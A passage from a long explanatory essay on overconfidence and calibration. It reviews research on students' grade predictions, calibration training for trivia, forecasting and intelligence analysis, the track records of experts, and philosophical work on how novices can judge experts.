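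| Information before setting a target | Average target | Average typed correctly | Reached target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5 | 25.8 | 23% |
| Own score on a practice round | 24.9 | 28.0 | 76% |
| Other students' scores | 24.3 | 26.5 | 70% |
| Both | 27.7 | 32.0 | 88% |

The payment rewarded caution, yet students without feedback, good and bad typists alike, set targets more than 50% above what they achieved. Seeing other people's scores helped students about as much as seeing their own, so they had probably misjudged the task more than their own ability.

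### Are low scorers "unskilled but aware"?

A student who predicts a B and gets a D may have doubted the prediction. Researchers check for such doubts by asking students how confident they are in their predictions, a rating they call a second-order judgment. In Miller and Geraci's *Unskilled but Aware* (2011), low scorers overpredicted their exam results more than high scorers did, but were less confident in their predictions. The researchers concluded that low scorers may be partly aware of how little they know about their own performance.

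The 653 students in Coutinho and colleagues' 2024 study showed the same difference.

| Quarter by exam score | Average overestimate, out of 100 | Confidence in the estimate, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 24.1 | 3.2 |
| Second | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Third | 5.9 | 3.7 |
| Top | −2.6 | 3.9 |

The low scorers' estimates were usually much further from the truth, but they were only 0.7 points less confident on a five-point scale. It is hard to know whether that difference is enough to count as awareness, because a student who is "moderately confident" might expect to be within 5 points of her score, or within 25.

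The evidence from other courses is weaker. Low scorers in one of Karaca and colleagues' courses were somewhat less confident than students in the third quarter, but the difference in the other course could have been due to chance. Low scorers' confidence did not clearly fall in either course after several disappointing grades. But those comparisons included only 53 and 32 students, so the researchers could have missed a modest fall.

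Another problem, which Morphew (2024) points out in *Unskilled and unaware?*, is that people tend to be less confident in predictions near the middle of a scale than in those near the ends. Low scorers more often predict middling grades, so they could report lower confidence without particularly doubting themselves.

Morphew therefore looked at whether students revised their predictions over the course of an exam. Students in three physics courses, one of which was probably the course in the feedback experiment, predicted their scores before and after each of three exams. Low scorers were too optimistic both times. Morphew counted a second prediction as efficient if it was within five points of the student's score or at least halved the error in the first prediction. In the first course, high scorers met this standard more often on all three exams, and Morphew concluded that the results support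 the "unskilled and unaware" explanation.

But this standard favours high scorers. Someone who predicts 90 before the exam, scores 92 and keeps that prediction afterwards counts as efficient. Someone who predicts 75, scores 50 and then lowers her prediction to 65 does not, even though she has corrected 10 points of her error. Low scorers in that course made larger corrections than high scorers. Taking the exam evidently gave them some idea that they had done badly, but they still underestimated how badly.

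Nuhfer and Fleisher (2026), in *Unskilled but Aware of It*, go further and argue that many low scorers know they have done poorly, and they take this as evidence against the dual-burden explanation. A group can overestimate its scores on average even if some of its members know they did poorly. Among the bottom quarter of students in Coutinho and colleagues' study, the overestimates had a standard deviation of 13 points. If the overestimates followed a bell curve, about one student in seven guessed within 10 points of their actual score, but nearly all the others guessed too high.

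### Why a bad grade teaches so little

Kruger and Dunning wondered how students could still overrate their grammar and logic after so many years of school. They suggested that people seldom criticize each other's abilities openly, that in some situations nobody finds out a decision was poor, and that people who learn they have failed still have to work out why.

Failure is harder to interpret than success. To do well in an exam, Maria has to know the material, make an effort and perhaps have a little luck. If she does badly, any of these could have been missing. She can acknowledge the bad grade, blame it on the questions or a bad night's sleep, and still predict a good one next time.

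Grades are frequent and hard to miss, so they remove the first two of these obstacles. Low scorers often keep overpredicting anyway, which suggests that much of the problem lies in how people explain a bad result, or whether they use it at all. In the typing experiment, students had little to explain away because the next round was the same as the practice round.

Low scorers' past exam results may also be less useful for predicting their next one. Geraci, Kurpad and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive errors in the classroom*, tested the idea that low scorers' results vary more from one exam to the next. If Maria's last four scores were 48, 72, 55 and 69, even her best prediction, 61, could easily be wrong by 10 points. Tom, who always scores close to 90, can predict his next result almost exactly. This variation could explain why low scorers' predictions are less accurate, but not why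 those predictions are usually too high.

Hope is a better explanation for that. *Unskilled and unaware in the classroom* reports three studies in which students' predictions were strongly biased towards the grades they wanted. The bias appeared more than a week before an exam, immediately after one, and across four exams in a semester. Low scorers who want much better grades than they usually get will therefore overpredict the most, even if everyone is equally hopeful.

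Kim, Chiu and Bregant (2015), in *Unskilled and Don't Want to Be Aware of It*, tested whether people avoid recognizing their own poor performance to feel better about themselves. After participants worked on visual puns, the researchers changed how relevant the task seemed to them as men or women. Low scorers overrated themselves less when the task seemed less relevant. Offers of money for accuracy have made little difference, so people who overrate themselves for this reason are probably not lying about their results and may sincerely believe what they would like to be true.

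More accurate predictions help a student only if she acts on them. The Learning Scientists' *Can Students Accurately Evaluate their own Test Performance?* describes a course that strongly emphasized accurate self-evaluation. Low scorers stayed too optimistic, and students who did badly on the first exam didn't study more for the second.

A chemistry course taught by Casselman and Atwood combined feedback on students' quiz results with guided study. According to Science News Explores' *Knowing what you don’t know can help your grades improve*, scores were about 4% higher overall than in a class without the programme, and about 11% higher among the weakest students, who had been the most overconfident. The guided study could have produced these gains without any change in self-assessment. To test this, a teacher would have to give some students the same study plan without asking them to predict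 anything.

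## Training people to state accurate probabilities

Students who predict their exam scores can check only one prediction every few weeks. In calibration training, people answer dozens or hundreds of questions, say how likely each answer is to be right, and then see how often they were right at each level of confidence. This usually makes them less overconfident. But, as Maria's example showed, people can become better calibrated just by changing the percentages they state. So we need to know whether trainees learned to tell good arguments from bad ones or only to state lower percentages.

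### How far off untrained people are

In *Calibration of Probabilities*, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) reviewed the early research and found that untrained people were overconfident on most tasks. The errors were largest when people gave ranges for unknown numbers. Researchers often asked for a range that had a 98% chance of containing the true number. Only 2% of the true numbers should have fallen outside these ranges, but 20 to 50% did.

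When people chose between two answers, their overconfidence depended on how hard the questions were. The review describes 16 experiments in which average accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. Confidence fell less than accuracy as the tests got harder, so people were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern known as the hard–easy effect.

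Knowing a subject well didn't make people better calibrated in it. Psychology graduate students answered 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge. They got 76% right on each set, and their calibration was no different between the two. Lichtenstein and colleagues had thought the students might judge the limits of their knowledge better in their own field.

Some people state fairly accurate probabilities without training. In a study Fischhoff and Beyth published in 1975, 150 Israeli students estimated the chances of 15 possible outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and Russia. Apart from the most extreme estimates and a dip at 70%, their probabilities closely matched how often the outcomes occurred. Test results also depend on the choice of questions. A short test may include many deceptive questions, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, which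 make people look worse calibrated than they usually are.

### What happens in a training session

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, ran one of the most intensive programmes, with up to 11 sessions per person. Each session went roughly like this:

1. The trainee answers 200 general knowledge questions, each with two options, and states the probability that each answer is right.
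2. The trainer groups the answers by stated probability and works out what share of each group was right.
3. The trainer plots these shares on a chart, with stated probability along the bottom and the share of right answers up the side. If the trainee is perfectly calibrated, the points lie on a diagonal line. Points below the line show overconfidence.
4. The trainer spends five to ten minutes discussing the chart with the trainee.
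5. At the next session, the trainee tries again with another 200 questions.

If trainees give ranges, the trainer counts how many contain the true number. When someone gives twenty ranges and is 90% sure of each, about 18 should contain the true number.

Trainers need many answers from each person because chance can hide errors in calibration. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated a person who says 20% when she should say 35%, and 80% when she should say 70%. On a test of 100 questions, she had up to a 50% chance of appearing perfectly calibrated. With too few answers, a trainer could even tell an underconfident person that she is overconfident.

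A trainee can also score well on calibration without giving useful information. She could make 18 of her 20 ranges absurdly wide and the other two absurdly narrow, so that exactly 90% contain the truth. With single answers, she could give her overall success rate as her probability of being right every time. To discourage this, Lichtenstein and colleagues suggested showing trainees their discrimination as well as their calibration.

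### Two ways to close the same gap

The psychologists Pauline and Joe Adams tested this kind of feedback in 1958. In each session, people decided whether 156 pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated. Fourteen people saw their calibration results after each of five sessions, and the gap between their confidence and their accuracy shrank by an average of 48%. Six others saw only a tally of the confidence levels they had used, and their gap grew by 36%.

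A gap between confidence and accuracy can shrink because confidence falls or because accuracy rises. An experiment by Stuart Oskamp, published in 1962, shows both. Students looked at the personality test results of 200 hospital patients and judged whether each patient had been admitted for psychiatric or medical reasons. They then judged the same 200 again with training. Oskamp taught half of the students four simple rules for reading the results and gave the other half feedback on their calibration.

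| | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught the rules, before | 67% | 78% | 11 points |
| Taught the rules, after | 73% | 78% | 5 points |
| Calibration feedback, before | 68% | 78% | 10 points |
| Calibration feedback, after | 68% | 74% | 6 points |

The two groups ended up with similar gaps between confidence and accuracy. The students who learned the rules had become better at the task, while those who received calibration feedback were right as often as before but somewhat less confident.

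### What trainees still know months later

In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's programme, calibration improved considerably, but nearly all of the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern. People seldom learn a difficult skill that quickly, so trainees may mainly have learned a simple correction, such as stating 100% confidence less often. Their discrimination did not improve.

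Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, retested 15 of the trainees three months to a year after their training. They compared the trainees with 12 untrained people and with eight researchers and assistants, themselves included, who knew the literature on overconfidence. Everyone answered 500 questions, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami has more people.

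| | Untrained | Trained | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 68% | 67% | 75% |
| Overconfidence | 5.7 points | −2.9 points | −6.8 points |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Share of answers given at 100% | 22% | 10% | 8% |
| Share of those that were right | 85% | 96% | 97% |

The trained group had the lowest calibration error and was still careful about claiming certainty. The researchers, who knew that people tend to be overconfident, had overcorrected and become underconfident.

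The 500 questions included easy and hard ones, so Lichtenstein and Fischhoff could also check how well people adjusted their confidence to difficulty. For each 10-point rise in accuracy from the hard questions to the easy ones, confidence should also have risen 10 points. It rose only about 3 points in the trained group, 4 in the untrained group and 6 among the researchers. The trained people lowered their confidence but got no better at recognizing which questions were hard.

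The trained group's good calibration may therefore have been partly luck. The researchers estimated that trained people would be neither overconfident nor underconfident on a test where they got about 63% right, close to the 67% they got on this one. On an easier test they would have been more underconfident, and untrained people might have looked better calibrated.

### Feedback on confidence and lessons in the subject

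In *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, Stone and Opel (2000) compared calibration feedback with teaching. They recruited 84 students who knew little about art history and showed them 100 slides of artworks, half easy and half hard. For each slide, students gave the probability that the work came from the later of two periods, such as the Renaissance rather than the Middle Ages.

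The researchers then randomly divided the students into three groups. One group received individual calibration charts and advice that emphasized avoiding extreme probabilities where appropriate. Another had a 30-minute art history lesson, and the third did an unrelated task. All the students then judged 100 new slides.

| Before → after | Calibration feedback | Art history lesson | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
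| Hard slides right | 56% → 58% | 57% → 71% | 58% → 60% |
| Overconfidence, hard slides (points) | 19 → 11 | 18 → 18 | 19 → 17 |
| Overconfidence, easy slides (points) | 4 → −2 | 4 → 11 | 5 → 2 |
| Discrimination, hard slides | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
| Brier score, hard slides | 0.293 → 0.259 | 0.287 → 0.233 | 0.286 → 0.273 |

Calibration feedback reduced overconfidence but did not improve discrimination. Students who received it rarely said 0% or 100% afterwards, and mostly used probabilities between 30% and 70%. Even so, their Brier score on the hard slides was worse than the 0.250 they would have got by saying 50% every time.

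The lesson improved discrimination and gave the best Brier score, but it didn't reduce overconfidence. On the easy slides, accuracy rose by about 7 points while average confidence rose by about 14, from 78% to 92%. Stone and Opel suggest that the lesson presented the features of each period as firm rules, so students expected to get nearly everything right once they had learned them.

Discrimination here means how well the students' probabilities separated later works from earlier ones. Knowing more about art improves it directly, so we can't tell from it whether the lesson made students better at sensing which of their own answers were wrong.

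*The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992) had reported a similar difference between calibration and discrimination in football forecasts. According to Stone and Opel, feedback on calibration reduced overconfidence but left discrimination unchanged, while feedback on discrimination improved neither. Telling people that they are poor at separating good forecasts from bad ones doesn't show them what to look for.

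An experiment by Sharp, Cutler and Penrod (1988) is an exception, because feedback improved discrimination but not calibration. Stone and Opel think the improvement may be an artefact of people using more levels of confidence after feedback, which can raise the discrimination score even if they have no better idea which answers are right.

### Does the training carry over to other subjects?

Being well calibrated about trivia has little use in itself, so training is useful only if it improves other kinds of judgment. In 1961, the Adamses reported a five-day experiment that tested this. People first judged the proportion of blue dots in a pattern, the truth of general statements, and the weight of objects they lifted blindfolded. On the last day they judged word pairs, which they had not practised. The eight people who had received calibration feedback on the earlier tasks had a smaller average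 gap between confidence and accuracy than eight who had not.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found a more limited effect, with trainees improving modestly on several related tasks and not at all on two others. The Adamses' trainees had practised several very different tasks, which may have helped them see that the lesson applied to more than one kind of question.

Bornstein and Zickafoose (1999), in *I Know I Know It, I Know I Saw It*, tested whether feedback on general knowledge could make eyewitnesses less overconfident. In their second experiment, 96 students watched a short film clip and took a general knowledge test. Two days later, they answered 50 questions about the clip. Just beforehand, some students read that they had been overconfident on the general knowledge test, others read that most people are overconfident, and the rest received no feedback.

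Students who received either message were 56% confident on average, compared with 69% for those who received neither. They were overconfident by 6 percentage points instead of 17. But they remembered no more of the film, and their confidence was no better a guide to which of their answers were right. Their calibration score, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy at each level of confidence, didn't improve either.

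The message about most people lowered confidence almost as much as the personal one (58% and 54%), although it contained no information about the student reading it. An underconfident student would have had just as much reason to lower her numbers, so the message is a poor way to find out which eyewitnesses to believe.

Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019), in *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, tested whether general training could help people in the oil industry, who often have to give ranges for uncertain quantities. The 54 participants were current and recent petroleum students, not working engineers. They answered general knowledge questions, such as how many countries the Nile crosses, with ranges meant to have an 80% chance of containing the right answer. About half then received a calibration chart and advice that included giving wider ranges.

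Before the training, 42% of this group's ranges contained the true number. Afterwards 59% did, still well short of 80%. But on questions about petroleum engineering, only about 50% did, almost the same as in the untrained group. Babadimas and colleagues suggest that the students didn't realize the lesson also applied to their own field.

They also point out that 50% is better than the trained group's original 42%, so some of the training may have carried over. The untrained group is a better comparison because it answered the same petroleum questions, but it is imperfect. The researchers moved two people who failed a quiz on the training materials into that group, and more of its members had studied calibration before. The study shows that the trained students' ranges contained the truth more often, but not that the students learned which of their estimates to trust.

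Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice report a more hopeful result in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*. They ran a forecasting tournament in which 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. They compared similar students and found that the more challenging version of the app's training, which took under 30 minutes, modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration and Brier scores. The training wasn't specific to football, so some of the benefit seems to have carried over to a new subject.

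However, a Brier score can improve just because forecasters lower their confidence, so this result doesn't show that the students got better at picking winners. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call it only a proof of concept.

### A commercial course for intelligence analysts

Several companies sell calibration training. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (2024), Kelly and Mandel independently tested one course, from Hubbard Decision Research, on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The online course takes three to four hours, includes six tests with feedback, and teaches two techniques for checking an answer.

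One technique is the equivalent bet. Suppose an analyst says she is 80% sure of an answer. To test this, she imagines choosing between winning $1,000 if the answer is right and spinning a wheel that gives her an 80% chance of the same prize. If she prefers the wheel, she is less than 80% sure and should lower her number. If she prefers to bet on her answer, she should raise it. The other technique, the premortem, asks her to assume that her answer is wrong, think of reasons why, and adjust it.

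Before and after the course, the analysts answered 20 true-or-false questions about which of two cities was larger, and gave 90% ranges for the populations of 20 other cities. Far too few of their ranges contained the true number at first, and the course greatly increased the share that did. On the true-or-false questions, though, they were already underconfident, and the course made them more so. Their accuracy fell from 80% to 76%, so their confidence must have fallen by more than 4 percentage points.

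Averaging the two tasks hides this problem because the opposite errors almost cancel out. Average overconfidence falls from 21 points to 1.

Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made analysts less confident without making them better at monitoring their own judgment. Better monitoring should have raised their confidence where it was too low. Analysts who improved more on one task also didn't improve more on the other. The study had no untrained comparison group, so practice could explain some of the changes, but practice can't easily explain why overconfidence shrank while underconfidence grew.

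The course materials may encourage excessive caution. They spend much more time on overconfidence than on underconfidence, and in the premortem analysts list only reasons why an answer could be wrong. An analyst who is already too cautious will probably become more so. That could be harmful, because a decision-maker has less to act on when a report gives a probability of 60% but the evidence supports 80%.

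### What commercial trainers claim

Douglas Hubbard, who founded the company, has reported that about 80% of trainees become perfectly calibrated on trivia within a few hours. In *Does “calibrated probability assessment” training work?*, a forum user says Hubbard's book also suggests that trainees get better at real forecasts, such as technology executives' predictions of which products will succeed. The user asked Hubbard for published studies showing that practice with trivia has this effect, and Hubbard referred the user back to the book.

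Short tests can't establish that someone is perfectly calibrated. The course tells trainees that when a calibrated person gives twenty 90% ranges, 17 to 19 of them usually contain the true number. But someone whose "90%" ranges contain the true number only 80% of the time would still get 17 or more right on about two tests in five. Some trainees will therefore pass by luck, especially if they take several tests and stop when they do well.

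The controlled experiments support part of the commercial claim. A few hours of feedback or less can make people much less overconfident on questions like the ones they practised. The evidence that this improves judgments at work is much weaker. Organizations would also need to know whether their staff are overconfident or underconfident before buying a course, since the analysts' results suggest that the same training can help with one kind of question and do harm with another.

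### An hour of training in a three-year forecasting tournament

The best evidence on real forecasts comes from a tournament sponsored by the US government's Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed nearly 500,000 forecasts by 2,860 volunteers on 344 questions, such as whether the United Nations would recognize a Palestinian state by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams, with or without an hour of training at the start.

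The training warned people against both overconfidence and excessive caution, and included a short test with feedback. It also taught ways to improve forecasts, such as asking how often similar events had happened in similar circumstances and averaging several opinions.

| | Average confidence | Forecasts right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
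| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| In a team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| In a team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Among people working alone, training cut overconfidence by about half, and the benefit did not fade over time. About two-thirds of the reduction came from lower confidence and the rest from slightly better accuracy. The reduction among teams was similar in size but could have been due to chance. Working in a team had a larger effect on accuracy than training did.

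The small gain in accuracy suggests that trained forecasters learned something besides caution. The advice on how to forecast may have produced the gain, since feedback on confidence alone didn't improve accuracy in Oskamp's experiment and didn't clearly improve it in Stone and Opel's. But all the trained forecasters received the full training, so Moore and colleagues couldn't test which part helped.

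Practice and regular scores don't seem to have had the same effect as the training. All the forecasters could see their Brier scores, yet those with two or three years' experience were about as well calibrated as those with one.

These volunteers were also unlike most trainees. About a quarter had doctorates, many spent several hours a week on their forecasts, and even the untrained ones were only slightly overconfident. Their main weakness was in forecasts made with 100% confidence, which came true only 84% of the time, less often than those made with 95% confidence (90%). Trained and untrained forecasters both showed this drop in accuracy.

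## The track records of experts, and how outsiders judge them

Unlike the volunteers in the forecasting tournament, some people have to judge uncertain events every working day. Weather forecasters and expert bridge players seem to have learned well from years of experience how far to trust their own judgment, while doctors and political experts have often remained overconfident. People who rely on experts therefore can't assume that a confident one is right, and they usually lack the knowledge to check.

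### Rain forecasts and bridge contracts

When American weather forecasters say there is a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler showed this in the 1970s with thousands of forecasts. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the Brier score in 1950.

The forecasters give high probabilities of rain on some days and low ones on others, rather than the average chance every day, and they are about right at each level.

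In bridge, a card game between two pairs, the players first bid for a contract to win at least a certain number of rounds. Gideon Keren asked players after the bidding how likely the contract was to succeed, and reported in 1987 that experts were almost perfectly calibrated while amateurs were overconfident.

Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022), in *Calibration and incentives*, repeated the amateur half of the study at four tournaments in Warsaw, where 190 players made 2,318 private forecasts. Contracts that players thought certain or almost certain succeeded only about 75% of the time, and those they thought nearly impossible succeeded about 40% of the time. The average forecast was 69%, but their regression results imply that roughly 61% of contracts succeeded.

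The researchers used the players' different roles in bridge to look for the cause of the amateurs' inflated forecasts. The declarer controls the play and wants the contract to succeed. The declarer's partner also wants it to succeed but takes no part in the play, and the two opponents want it to fail. Wishful thinking should have led both the declarer and the partner to give higher forecasts than their opponents, while faith in one's own skill should have raised only the declarer's. All four players gave similar forecasts, so the amateurs seem mainly to have misjudged the cards.

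At two of the tournaments, three randomly chosen players won up to 200 złoty (about €46) depending on their Brier scores. Forecasts at these tournaments were no better than at the other two, where the prizes didn't depend on accuracy. With so few tournaments and such small prizes, the researchers could have missed a modest benefit.

The difference between experts and amateurs doesn't prove that experience improved the experts' calibration. Bridge players who judge the odds well win more often, so they are more likely to become experts. Being good at judging a contract also may not help a player judge herself. As an earlier section described, competitive bridge players made overconfident predictions about their next session even though they remembered their past results accurately.

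### Doctors and political experts

Doctors are often poor judges of their own competence. In 2006, Davis and colleagues reviewed 20 comparisons between doctors' self-ratings and outside assessments. In 13 of them, the two had little or no relationship, or doctors who rated themselves higher did worse.

Doctors can also be far too sure of particular diagnoses. In 2013, Meyer and colleagues gave 118 American physicians two easier and two harder written cases.

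| | Easier cases | Harder cases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 55% | 6% |
| Average confidence, out of 10 | 7.2 | 6.4 |

The doctors were hardly less confident on the harder cases, which they almost always got wrong. The more confident they were, the fewer further tests they asked for, so their overconfidence could have stopped them from finding their mistakes. The researchers chose those cases for their difficulty, so doctors in ordinary practice are wrong much less often. But doctors have also been overconfident with real patients. In a 1981 study by Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead of more than 1,500 patients with coughs, doctors greatly overestimated the chance of pneumonia.

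Barone and colleagues describe a more recent study by Porto's group in which 40 first-year surgical trainees removed a pig's gallbladder by keyhole surgery. The quarter with the lowest outside ratings overrated their performance, and the quarter with the highest underrated theirs. As in the 1999 studies, chance could have produced part of this pattern, but the gap between the trainees' ratings and the outside ratings is a good reason to give trainees outside feedback.

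Philip Tetlock, who later helped run the forecasting tournament, collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 political and economic experts over about two decades. He reported in 2005 that events they considered impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time, and that more than a quarter of their "sure things" didn't happen. Experts forecasting in their own field did little better than experts from other fields. The experts journalists consulted most were, if anything, more overconfident.

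In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi cites evidence of experts' errors to argue that their judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, or even than chance. He adds that experts have much the same biases as novices. The claim about accuracy may be true of some long-range political forecasts, but it is too broad for experts in general. Weather forecasters do much better than chance, and even Tetlock's experts clearly beat a group of undergraduates.

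### Why some experts know when they are right

The fields with good records have several things in common.

| | When the outcome is known | Similar past cases | Do they state probabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain forecasters | Within a day or so | Thousands | Yes, as part of the job |
| Expert bridge players | Within minutes | Thousands | No, but their bids depend on the odds |
| Doctors making diagnoses | Often late or never | Many for common illnesses, few for rare ones | Seldom |
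| Political experts | Often after years, and open to dispute | Few | Seldom |

A fast, clear outcome lets people connect a mistake with the judgment that led to it, but doctors often don't get one. If a patient recovers without help, a wrong diagnosis can seem right. If she gets worse, she may go to another doctor, and the first never learns of the mistake.

People need the outcomes of many similar cases to check their calibration, but a political expert may see only a few comparable revolutions in a career.

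Forecasts stated as numbers can be scored for accuracy. Someone who says only that a government "could well fall" can claim to have been right whatever happens.

These conditions aren't always enough. Amateur bridge players also learn the outcome of each deal within minutes, and students receive clear grades, yet both groups often remain overconfident. Experts may pay more attention to their errors, or have more practice at working out what caused them. Tomorrow's rain is also easier to predict than a revolution, and weather forecasters can start from a computer's prediction. With only a few fields to compare, researchers can't tell how much each difference matters.

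### Knowing terms that don't exist

Experts may also be wrong about which facts they know. Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning tested this in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015) by asking people about things nobody could know. In one experiment, people rated their knowledge of personal finance and then their familiarity with 15 financial terms, three of which were made up, including "annualized credit". Psychologists call it *overclaiming* when someone claims to know a made-up term.

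People who thought they knew more about finance overclaimed more, even compared with others who knew just as much. Two other results suggest that they weren't simply giving high ratings to everything. People who thought they knew a lot about biology, for instance, overclaimed more in biology than in other subjects. And in an experiment that Bownds (2015) describes in *Overclaiming*, people took either an easy or a hard geography quiz. The easy quiz made people feel more expert, and they then claimed to know more places that don't exist.

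In *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) found that true experts overclaimed less, while people who saw themselves as experts overclaimed more. Real knowledge reduced overclaiming most among people who rated their own knowledge highly. The people most likely to claim to know a made-up term are therefore those who wrongly see themselves as experts.

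### The novice's problem

To an outsider, that person can look just like a real expert. Plato raised the problem in the *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. This resembles the dual-burden explanation, because a person who lacks a skill may be unable to recognize it in others. In Kruger and Dunning's experiment, students who were weak at grammar also graded their classmates' tests less accurately.

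People who know little about a field may also be less willing to trust those who know more. *Trespassing Onto Other Experts’ Turf* (Ballantyne and Dunning, 2018) reports that people who lacked basic knowledge of scientific method were the most dismissive of scientists, while those who understood it well were more trusting. This is only a correlation, and people who already distrust scientists may learn less science.

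The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replied that a novice can have good reasons to trust one expert over another even if they can't follow either expert's reasoning. He compared the novice to a juror who hears two conflicting eyewitnesses. The juror didn't see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is.

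Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that outsiders could use to judge experts: their past record, agreement from other experts, how they respond to each other's arguments, their credentials, and their interests. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that people use such evidence and that it is often useful, but argues that it fails in lasting disputes, such as those over climate change, where people most need it.

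### Track records

Goldman thought that an expert's past record may be the best evidence a novice has. A novice can't calculate when the next solar eclipse will happen, but can see on the day whether an astronomer predicted it correctly. If the astronomer's predictions keep coming true, the novice has good reason to trust the next one without understanding how astronomers make them.

An expert's track record is informative when the expert made clear predictions beforehand and anyone can see the outcomes. It misleads if people notice only the successes. Someone guessing the answers to ten yes-or-no questions has about a 5% chance of getting at least eight right, so among 100 pundits who are guessing, about five will have impressive records. To tell skill from luck, a novice needs to see more predictions, including the failures.

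The track record must also be about the question you want answered. Levy gives the example of a mechanic who replaces your brake pads. If the brakes work afterwards, you know that the mechanic can fit pads, but not that you needed new ones.

In other cases, experts disagree about what happened. Economists and epidemiologists still argue over whether Covid lockdowns did more good than harm, partly because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Levy suggests that disputes tend not to last when the track records are clear and visible, so track records help least in the disputes that remain.

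### Agreement among experts

Two experts who agree should usually be stronger evidence than one, but Goldman showed that this depends on how the second expert reached her opinion. His extreme case is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, because they would have agreed with him even if he had been wrong.

Suppose a patient thinks there is a 50% chance that an operation is right for her. Her doctor would recommend it 80% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. The recommendation is therefore four times as likely if the operation is right, which raises her belief to 80%. A second doctor then agrees with the first. Goldman's formula multiplies the two pieces of evidence:

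combined strength = 4 × (chance of agreement if the first doctor is right ÷ chance of agreement if the first doctor is wrong)

| Second doctor | Agrees if the first is right | Agrees if the first is wrong | Patient's new belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examines her independently | 80% | 20% | 94% |
| Checks the first doctor's reasons but misses some errors | 90% | 60% | 86% |
| Always copies the first doctor | 100% | 100% | 80% |

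The second doctor's agreement is some evidence that the first doctor is right, as long as she is more likely to agree when he is right than when he is wrong. She doesn't have to be completely independent of him.

For the same reason, a novice shouldn't just count how many experts hold each view. Agreement among a few independent and reliable experts can be better evidence than agreement among a larger group that follows one leader. Goldman says that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he wouldn't conclude that a novice should believe the creationists.

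Levy objects that outsiders can't easily judge how independently experts reach their conclusions. Scientists have to rely on each other's results, often within teams of hundreds, and a novice can't tell healthy reliance from herd behaviour. Critics of climate science use this uncertainty when they call the consensus "groupthink". But a novice can still use the consensus as evidence without knowing exactly how independent the scientists are. If she believes that they at least sometimes catch each other's mistakes, their near-unanimity should raise her confidence, though by less than if they had all worked alone.

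### Debates, credentials and interests

A novice who can't follow a technical argument may still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman treats this as modest evidence that the first expert knows more. Such evidence is most useful for exposing people who know little about the subject. Levy points out that it can mislead when both sides are well prepared, because a skilled debater can sound more convincing than a real expert who argues badly. Goldman also warns that quick, smooth answers may come from coaching.

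Credentials are a form of agreement, since they show that other experts once judged the person competent. They help a novice rule out people with no training, but in lasting disputes both sides often have impressive credentials. Levy's examples include Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences who became an ally of climate sceptics.

Credentials can also be in the wrong subject. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) uses the term "epistemic trespassers" for experts who pass judgment in fields where they lack the evidence or the skills to interpret it. Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes in chemistry and peace, then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When medical researchers tested the doses and found no such benefits, he accused them of fraud and careless science.

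It isn't always clear where one field ends. No geologist, climatologist, oceanographer or paleontologist has all the expertise needed to determine what killed the dinosaurs. Ballantyne concludes that experts should be much less confident about such questions. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that an outsider with relevant skills can sometimes be justified in giving an opinion, but only if she also has a good sense of whom to defer to and how. Tetlock's results suggest that the boundaries between fields may matter less than we would expect in political forecasting, because specialists had little advantage.

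An expert's interests are often easier for a novice to check. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This gap is a good reason for caution, although companies may also have chosen to study more promising drugs. Checking interests helps less when both sides have them. Climate sceptics, for example, accuse scientists of protecting their grants, and Levy doubts that novices can work out whose interests distort the evidence more.

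Levy concludes that a novice who tries to use these signs to settle an expert dispute is behaving like a trespasser, because using them properly takes expertise of its own. People mostly use the signs to extend trust they already have. For instance, someone who trusts universities will trust a professor, while someone who distrusts them may trust a critic.

This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes the signs will settle every dispute, but Goldman was asking only for a reason to trust one expert somewhat more than another. A sign can provide that even if it sometimes misleads.

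### Confidence as a sign of knowledge
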